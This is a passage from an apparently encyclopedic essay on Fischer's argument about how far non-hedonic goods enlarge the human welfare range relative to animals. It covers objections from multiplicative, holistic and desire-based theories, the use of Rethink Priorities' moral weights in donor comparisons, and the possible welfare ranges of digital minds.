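All of these calculations treat welfare as a sum. Richard Yetter Chappell, an objective list theorist, argues in his work on value holism that we can't determine the value of a good in isolation. For example, how much having a child adds to your life may depend on whether you already have one. St. Jules cited Chappell as someone who would agree that torture combined with the greatest non-hedonic goods is bad overall at that moment. This support may be weaker than it seems, because the essay St. Jules cited proposes a multiplicative model of welfare.

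If goods multiply rather than add, agreement about Tim no longer limits their value. Derek Parfit suggested that what is good for us may be a compound, such as knowledge that we also enjoy or want. Suppose that knowledge and friendship make an enjoyable moment nine times as good but add nothing to a moment of agony. Tim would then be as badly off as hedonism implies, but his best possible state would be nine times as good as hedonism implies. An additive theorist would have to describe this as a case where s is zero. Fischer's conclusion therefore depends completely on the assumption that goods and bads add. The assumption is common, and Fischer did say that he was thinking of them as "straightforwardly additive".

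A more radical objection challenges the idea of weighing goods against bads. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, points out that the usual theories all assume goods can offset bads. If they can't, Tim is badly off however valuable his friendships are, and his case can't help us measure that value.

A different problem concerns time. David Velleman's "Well-Being and Time" (1991) argues that the welfare in a life is not the sum of the welfare in its moments. A marriage that fails and teaches you something may be better for you than one that just fails, even if every moment feels the same, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Achievement seems to work the same way. If Ana, the schoolteacher, finishes her history of the town after twenty years, it is odd to ask how much of that good she had on any one day.

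A welfare range covers only welfare at a time, so goods that improve a life as a whole may fall outside it. That protects Fischer's conclusion about ranges but makes it less useful. In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) cites Fischer for the view that the choice of theory has a limited but real influence on estimates of capacity, and warns against confusing welfare at a moment with welfare over a whole life. Suppose that Ana's moments add up to 1,000 units and that finishing the book makes her life as a whole better by another 1,000. Her life is then twice as good, but her welfare range hasn't changed. Velleman thought that a cow has no welfare over time, beyond its welfare at each moment, because it can't conceive of itself as lasting through time. If he is right, humans have a further advantage that Tim's case doesn't measure.

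### Desires without a limit

St. Jules described a desire theory that might put humans further ahead of animals than Fischer's objective list does. Tim could be undergoing torture to save other people because that is what he most wants. If satisfying that desire is good for him, the benefit grows with the number of people he saves. If he gives a stranger's torture a hundredth of the weight of his own and spares a million strangers, satisfying the desire is 10,000 times as good for him as his agony is bad. On this view, his welfare range has no upper limit, and hens presumably have no desires like that.

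St. Jules doubted that this is psychologically realistic. If we compare people by how strongly something motivates them, torture is probably near the maximum, and Tim's concern for a million strangers can't be 10,000 times stronger. Many philosophers would also deny that everything we want is part of our own welfare, since otherwise it is hard to make sense of self-sacrifice. If desires count only when they are about one's own life, the welfare range is no longer unlimited. But Fischer's argument doesn't include this restriction, and it needs one like it to cover desire theories.

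In *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonic views* (2024), St. Jules questioned whether desires should be measured against suffering. Many humans would endure severe pain for their children or their projects, and other animals probably wouldn't endure as much for anything, so human desires look much stronger on this measure. But someone who readily endures pain may just care less about pain than others do. The measure also gives the most fanatical people by far the largest welfare ranges, because they would suffer almost anything for their cause. This is a problem for both Fischer and his opponents, since Fischer also measures everything else Tim has in units of Tim's pain.

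St. Jules's own case for animals does not use that unit. He argues that chickens probably have conscious desires, and that these may be at least a modest fraction as strong as ours if we measure a desire's strength by how strongly it holds attention. If comparisons between species are impossible, we have no particular reason to favour humans. If we instead scale every individual's desires to the same range, a hen has as much at stake as a person.

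Tatjana Višak (2022) argues on different grounds that individuals of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities. A review of her book, *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her reply to Shelly Kagan, who thinks that friendships and achievements generally make humans better off than animals with lower capacities. Višak asks why a solitary animal should count as worse off than a social one just because it has no meaningful relationships. An objective list theorist could answer that friendship is good for anyone who can have it and that the solitary animal is unlucky to be a kind of animal that can't. But the theorist then needs a reason to judge a tiger's welfare by a list that philosophers drew up with humans in mind.

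Someone might accept that a hen's range is 0.1 of a human's under hedonism but agree with Višak about objective goods. Switching theories would then raise the hen's range tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and an animal that started at 0.01 would gain a hundredfold. Fischer's limit doesn't apply to changes that favour animals, because he looked for the theory that puts humans furthest ahead.

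## Use in comparing animals and digital minds, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, Rethink Priorities published welfare range estimates for 11 farmed species, which showed how Fischer's factor affects a real comparison. The median estimates, as fractions of the human range, were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp and 0.031 for shrimp. The team used several models to combine over 90 traits that might go with more intense pleasures and pains. It then adjusted the results for how fast each species might experience time and for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The estimates in Fischer's 2024 book are similar.

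The distributions behind these medians are very wide. For chickens, the 5th percentile is 0.002 and the 95th is 0.869. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders and is more confident in a looser claim: if hedonism is true and these animals are sentient, the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are probably within a factor of 10 of each other. It gave that claim a probability of 65%.

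The estimates also don't mean that one person is worth three chickens, because they leave out lifespan and how well the animals are actually doing. An animal with half a human's welfare range and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80. Fischer complained that he kept seeing people reason that 100 humans equal about 33 chickens. That reasoning also multiplies by 0.332 when it should divide, which would give about 300 chickens.

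### What a factor of 3 does to a donor's choice

The table shows how Karnofsky's advantage of 10,000 for the cage-free campaigns, and an advantage of 10, would change if non-hedonic goods and bads enlarged the human welfare range but not the hen's.

| Advantage at equal weights | Hen's range under hedonism | Advantage under hedonism | With a factor of 3 | With a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
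| 10,000 | 0.332 (median) | 3,320 | 1,107 | 332 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (5th percentile) | 20 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.332 (median) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

A donor who starts from 10,000 should prefer the hens in every case, even at the 5th percentile. A donor who starts from 10 should prefer the hens under hedonism, be almost indifferent with a factor of 3, and prefer the humans with a factor of 10. The choice of theory also adds less uncertainty than the hedonistic estimate, which varies more than 400-fold between its 5th and 95th percentiles.

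Rethink Priorities advised that someone who rejects hedonism might cut the animal estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more. In its example of moving hens from cages to an aviary for a year, if a hen's welfare range is 0.332, moving 12 hens does as much good as saving one year of healthy human life. Dividing the range by 3 raises the number to 36 hens, and dividing it by 10 raises it to 120.

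Some real comparisons are close enough for this to matter. In *Net global welfare may be negative and declining* (September 2023), Kyle Fish multiplied the populations of humans and farmed animals by their welfare ranges and by rough guesses about how well each species is doing. He concluded that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh everything good in human life. A commenter objected that a factor of 3 would reverse this conclusion, and that Fischer's reason for not worrying about the factor, the huge advantage of the hen campaigns, doesn't apply here.

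The commenter seems to be right. If humanity's total range is 1 and people are on average 60% of the way to their best state, they contribute 0.6. Fish gave farmed animals a little over twice humanity's total and put most of them a bit less than halfway to their worst state, so they contribute roughly −0.9. Tripling the human contribution gives 1.8, and any factor above about 1.5 makes the sum positive. This assumes that people have 60% of the non-hedonic goods they could have, which may be generous.

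### Simnegar's challenge and the evidence on pain

In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Ariel Simnegar (2023) used the estimates to argue that Open Philanthropy should spend most of its "neartermist" funding, which is meant to help those alive now or soon, on animals. He estimated that the average cage-free campaign is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, or 100 times if the remaining opportunities are ten times worse than the average. He then looked for beliefs that could still justify a funder in preferring the human charities.

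According to Simnegar, rejecting hedonism wouldn't erase the hens' advantage even if pleasure and pain were only 1% of what matters. The funder would have to think they make up about 0.1% of the human welfare range. But that holds only for his average figure, an advantage of 1,000, which a hedonic share of 1% divides by 100 to leave 10. Dividing his marginal figure of 100 in the same way leaves no advantage. With Fischer's cautious factor of 10, the hens would still be ahead by 10 to 1 at the margin.

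Simnegar thought a share of 0.1% was incompatible with how people in severe pain see their lives. He cited figures showing that extreme pain or discomfort lowers health-related quality of life by 41%. Nerve damage lowers it by 39% when diabetes is the cause and by 85% in failed back surgery syndrome. People with cluster headaches are much more likely to be suicidal, and patients with chronic musculoskeletal pain would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a four-in-five chance of a cure.

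Most of these figures combine pain with the other losses an illness causes. Someone whose back surgery failed may be unable to work or to pick up a child, and an objective list theorist can count those losses as bad apart from how they feel. The 41% figure probably isolates pain better, because "extreme pain or discomfort" is an answer on the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire that has separate questions on mobility, self-care and usual activities. But it doesn't support Fischer's verdict on Tim. Health economists put full health at 1 and death at 0, so a person who loses 41% is still at 0.59. Tim is in worse pain than that, but the figure doesn't imply that his welfare would be negative.

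A patient who accepts a 1-in-5 risk of death for a cure is treating the condition as a loss of at least a fifth of the value of a healthy life. Suppose that, when healthy, this patient would have every non-hedonic good and the greatest pleasure, and that the welfare range is symmetrical. If pleasure and pain made up 0.1% of the range, going from the greatest pleasure to the worst pain would remove only 0.2% of the value of that life, and a cure would justify at most a 1-in-500 risk of death. Accepting a 1-in-5 risk makes sense only if pleasure and pain make up at least 10% of the range, which is also Fischer's cautious figure.

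However, real patients don't have every possible non-hedonic good. If they have a tenth of them, the minimum share is about 1%, and it is lower still if they want a cure partly to regain lost abilities. So the gamble is strong evidence against a share of 0.1%, but much weaker evidence for a share of 10%.

Simnegar also cited a poll of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Most said they would give up years of extreme good, hedonic or otherwise, to avoid one day of drowning in lava. Nearly a third said that no amount of happiness could compensate. This resembles the trade between separate times that St. Jules suggested, and it gives a far more extreme result than Fischer's argument. If a year with every non-hedonic good isn't worth one such day, then a day of those goods is worth less than a 365th of a day of the pain, and they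 hardly enlarge the welfare range. But effective altruists are not a random sample of people, and presumably none of them has experienced the pain they were asked about.

In his own thought experiment, hundreds of people are in extreme pain, and one other person has extraordinary love, knowledge and friendship. If non-hedonic goods make the human range 1,000 times larger, this world is good on balance. The example avoids one difficulty with Tim, since nobody's pain interferes with anybody's friendships. But many people think that no amount of good fortune for one person can make up for the agony of hundreds of others, so they can deny that this world is good on balance without thinking that the goods are small.

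### Open Philanthropy's reply

In reply to Simnegar, Oehlsen put the gap at less than a factor of 10, which she considered well within the margin of error. She thought the three most important inputs were the moral weights, whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good, and how many humans or chickens an extra grant reaches. Instead of Rethink Priorities' moral weights, Open Philanthropy used weights based partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser. When Simnegar suggested these weights must be 10 to 100 times lower, Oehlsen said the difference came from all three inputs together.

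If the gap is that small, the choice between theories of welfare could decide which grant is better. But nobody outside the organisation could simply divide its figure by 3, because the lower weights might already include an allowance for knowledge and friendship, which dividing would count twice. Simnegar had asked how much weight pleasure and pain had in its theory of welfare, and he pointed out that the reply didn't answer this.

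In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why the estimates had not changed his view. Someone who is unsure how to compare two species has to average over several hypotheses, and the result depends on which species is the unit. Shulman's example was an elephant and a fruit fly, but the same problem arises when someone is unsure which theory of welfare is true. Suppose hedonism and an objective list theory are equally likely. Under hedonism, a hen's range is 0.332 of a human's, and under the objective list theory, the human range is 1,000 times larger than it is under hedonism. If the human is the unit, the hen's average value is about 0.17. If the hen is the unit, the human's average value is about 1,500 hens, so a hen is worth about 0.0007 of a human.

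With a factor of 3 in place of 1,000, the two averages are 0.22 and 0.17, so the choice between them hardly matters. This is a benefit of Fischer's argument, if it works. The argument doesn't help with Shulman's main worry, that the amount of feeling in a brain might grow with the number of computations that reward and punishment adjust. An elephant's brain might then have millions of times more feeling than a fly's. The Moral Weight Project's team answered, much as Dawkins had suggested, that an animal with more neurons could also have less need for intense pain.

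### Laing's multiplication

Nick Laing (2024), in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, objected to Fischer's remark that even a factor of 10 might not be practically relevant. Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, thought it was too early to judge that in the middle of a calculation with other difficult choices still to come. He listed four places where he thought the project had leaned towards animals. He put no number on the first, the sympathies of the researchers. The others were:

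- assuming hedonism, worth a factor of 1.5 to 10;
- giving neuron counts little weight, worth 1.5 to 5 (a pig has 200 times fewer neurons than a human, but its estimated range is only about half as large);
- treating a behaviour such as anxiety as a sign of equally intense experience in every species that shows it, worth 2 to 10, which was Laing's guess.

The product of these factors is between about 5 and 500. At 500, the advantage of 3,320 in the table falls to about 7, which errors in the cost estimates could eliminate.

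Fischer replied that the question is whether the choices were wrong, not whether they favour animals. He added that even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold; it would cut them by a fifth. He also named three choices that had gone against animals. The project gave them no credit for senses that humans lack, such as magnetoreception. It treated animals as lacking any trait for which evidence was missing. It also gave considerable weight to brain measures that Fischer thought made the differences between species implausibly large. Laing doubted that any of these would change the results by more than a factor of 2.

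Laing is right that the factors multiply, and Fischer considers only one of them when he defends a "modest" factor. But their product reaches 500 only if every factor is at its maximum. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the ranges gives about 47, which favours the hens by about 70 to 1 in Karnofsky's example. Some of the factors may also overlap. If extra neurons matter because they let humans learn, plan and fall in love, someone who has already enlarged the human range for knowledge and love shouldn't enlarge it again for the neurons.

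### Toy models and donor tools

Doubts about the estimates continued in June 2025 with the post *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most of this debate took place. A year later, Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, criticised the model that most influences the results, which counts how many of 48 traits a species has. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, for example, although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Brobin also pointed out that the estimates would change enormously if some traits multiply each other's effects. *The Acuity Problem* (August 2026) adds that such traits may be evidence of how many levels of pain an animal can distinguish, which doesn't necessarily indicate how bad the worst level is.

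Fischer agreed with all of Brobin's points. He called the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own, and said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He thought the models made sense only alongside more general arguments that differences between species are likely to be small if hedonism is true, and a policy of not assuming differences that nobody can justify. This makes Tim's case more important. If the main support for small differences depends on hedonism, people who reject hedonism need another reason to accept a similar conclusion, and Fischer offers Tim's case as that reason.

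In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched two tools that apply such views to donations. The Cross-Cause Fund divides donors' money between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, and distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. The Donor Compass is a quiz that recommends a split based on the user's own beliefs. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists the inputs of the model behind both tools, which include attitudes to risk, the probability that each kind of animal matters at all, and a weight for each species, but not a theory of welfare. The model counts benefits to animals in years of suffering averted, so a donor who believes in non-hedonic goods has to account for them through the species weights.

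To apply Fischer's factor, the donor should raise the weight on years of human life saved rather than cut the chicken's weight by two thirds. The unit of comparison is a human year lived with disability, and much of what is bad about disability is suffering. Fischer's factor makes a human life with friends and knowledge in it more valuable, but it doesn't make a hen's pain matter less relative to an equally intense human pain. With a factor of 3, the change could triple the value of saving someone from malaria while adding little to the value of treating a painful disease.

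The organisation plans to add the capabilities approach, which judges lives by what individuals can do and be, and so resembles an objective list theory. Marcus Davis, its chief executive, said that the quiz simplifies the animal weights and that people with detailed views should use its advanced mode. The model already covers more than ten moral theories, but Davis wants it to capture more of their relevant features.

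### Digital minds

Fischer's factor can't simply be applied to computers, because Tim's case limits the value of his non-hedonic goods by comparing them with his pain. A system with goals and a great deal of knowledge but no feelings would have a welfare range of zero under hedonism. Its range might be above zero under a desire theory or an objective list theory, but multiplying the hedonistic range of zero by any factor would still give zero.

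If the same list of goods and bads applies to everyone, Fischer's figures imply a rough ceiling for digital minds. With a factor of 3, non-hedonic goods and bads make up at most two thirds of the human welfare range, so a system that could feel nothing but could have all of them to the extent that humans can would have at most that share. Switching from hedonism to the objective list could lower a hen's range from 0.33 to 0.11 of a human's and raise this system's from 0 to 0.67. With Fischer's factor of 10, the system could reach 0.9. A factor chosen to avoid overstating a hen's range could therefore overstate a machine's. A system that knew far more than any human might exceed even 0.9.

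Some philosophers would deny that such a system has any welfare. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* describes a zombie that goes to the office, prepares classes and writes papers without experiencing any of it. Its life could be useful to other people, but nothing in it seems good or bad for the zombie. If this is right, a system without consciousness has a welfare range of zero on every theory. The example does not address a system that is conscious but never feels pleasure or pain.

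Fischer thinks comparing AI systems with animals is "basically intractable" for now if hedonism is true, because we have no reason to think any state of a computer is the same type as a state of a biological organism. He doesn't think the comparison is intractable under other theories, but says it would need a different method from the Moral Weight Project's. In 2025 Rethink Priorities built a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally.

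Shulman worries about systems that do have feelings. He thinks a giant AI mind could have much more expected welfare than a human, because reward and punishment would adjust far more computations in it. He imagines one mind directing billions of robot bodies, and warns that counting its welfare at only a tenth of what the same robots would have as separate minds could be a moral catastrophe, since people might then give the unpleasant work to the large mind and the pleasant work to small ones. Tim's case can't settle how much weight to give the large mind, because Shulman is asking how much it can feel.
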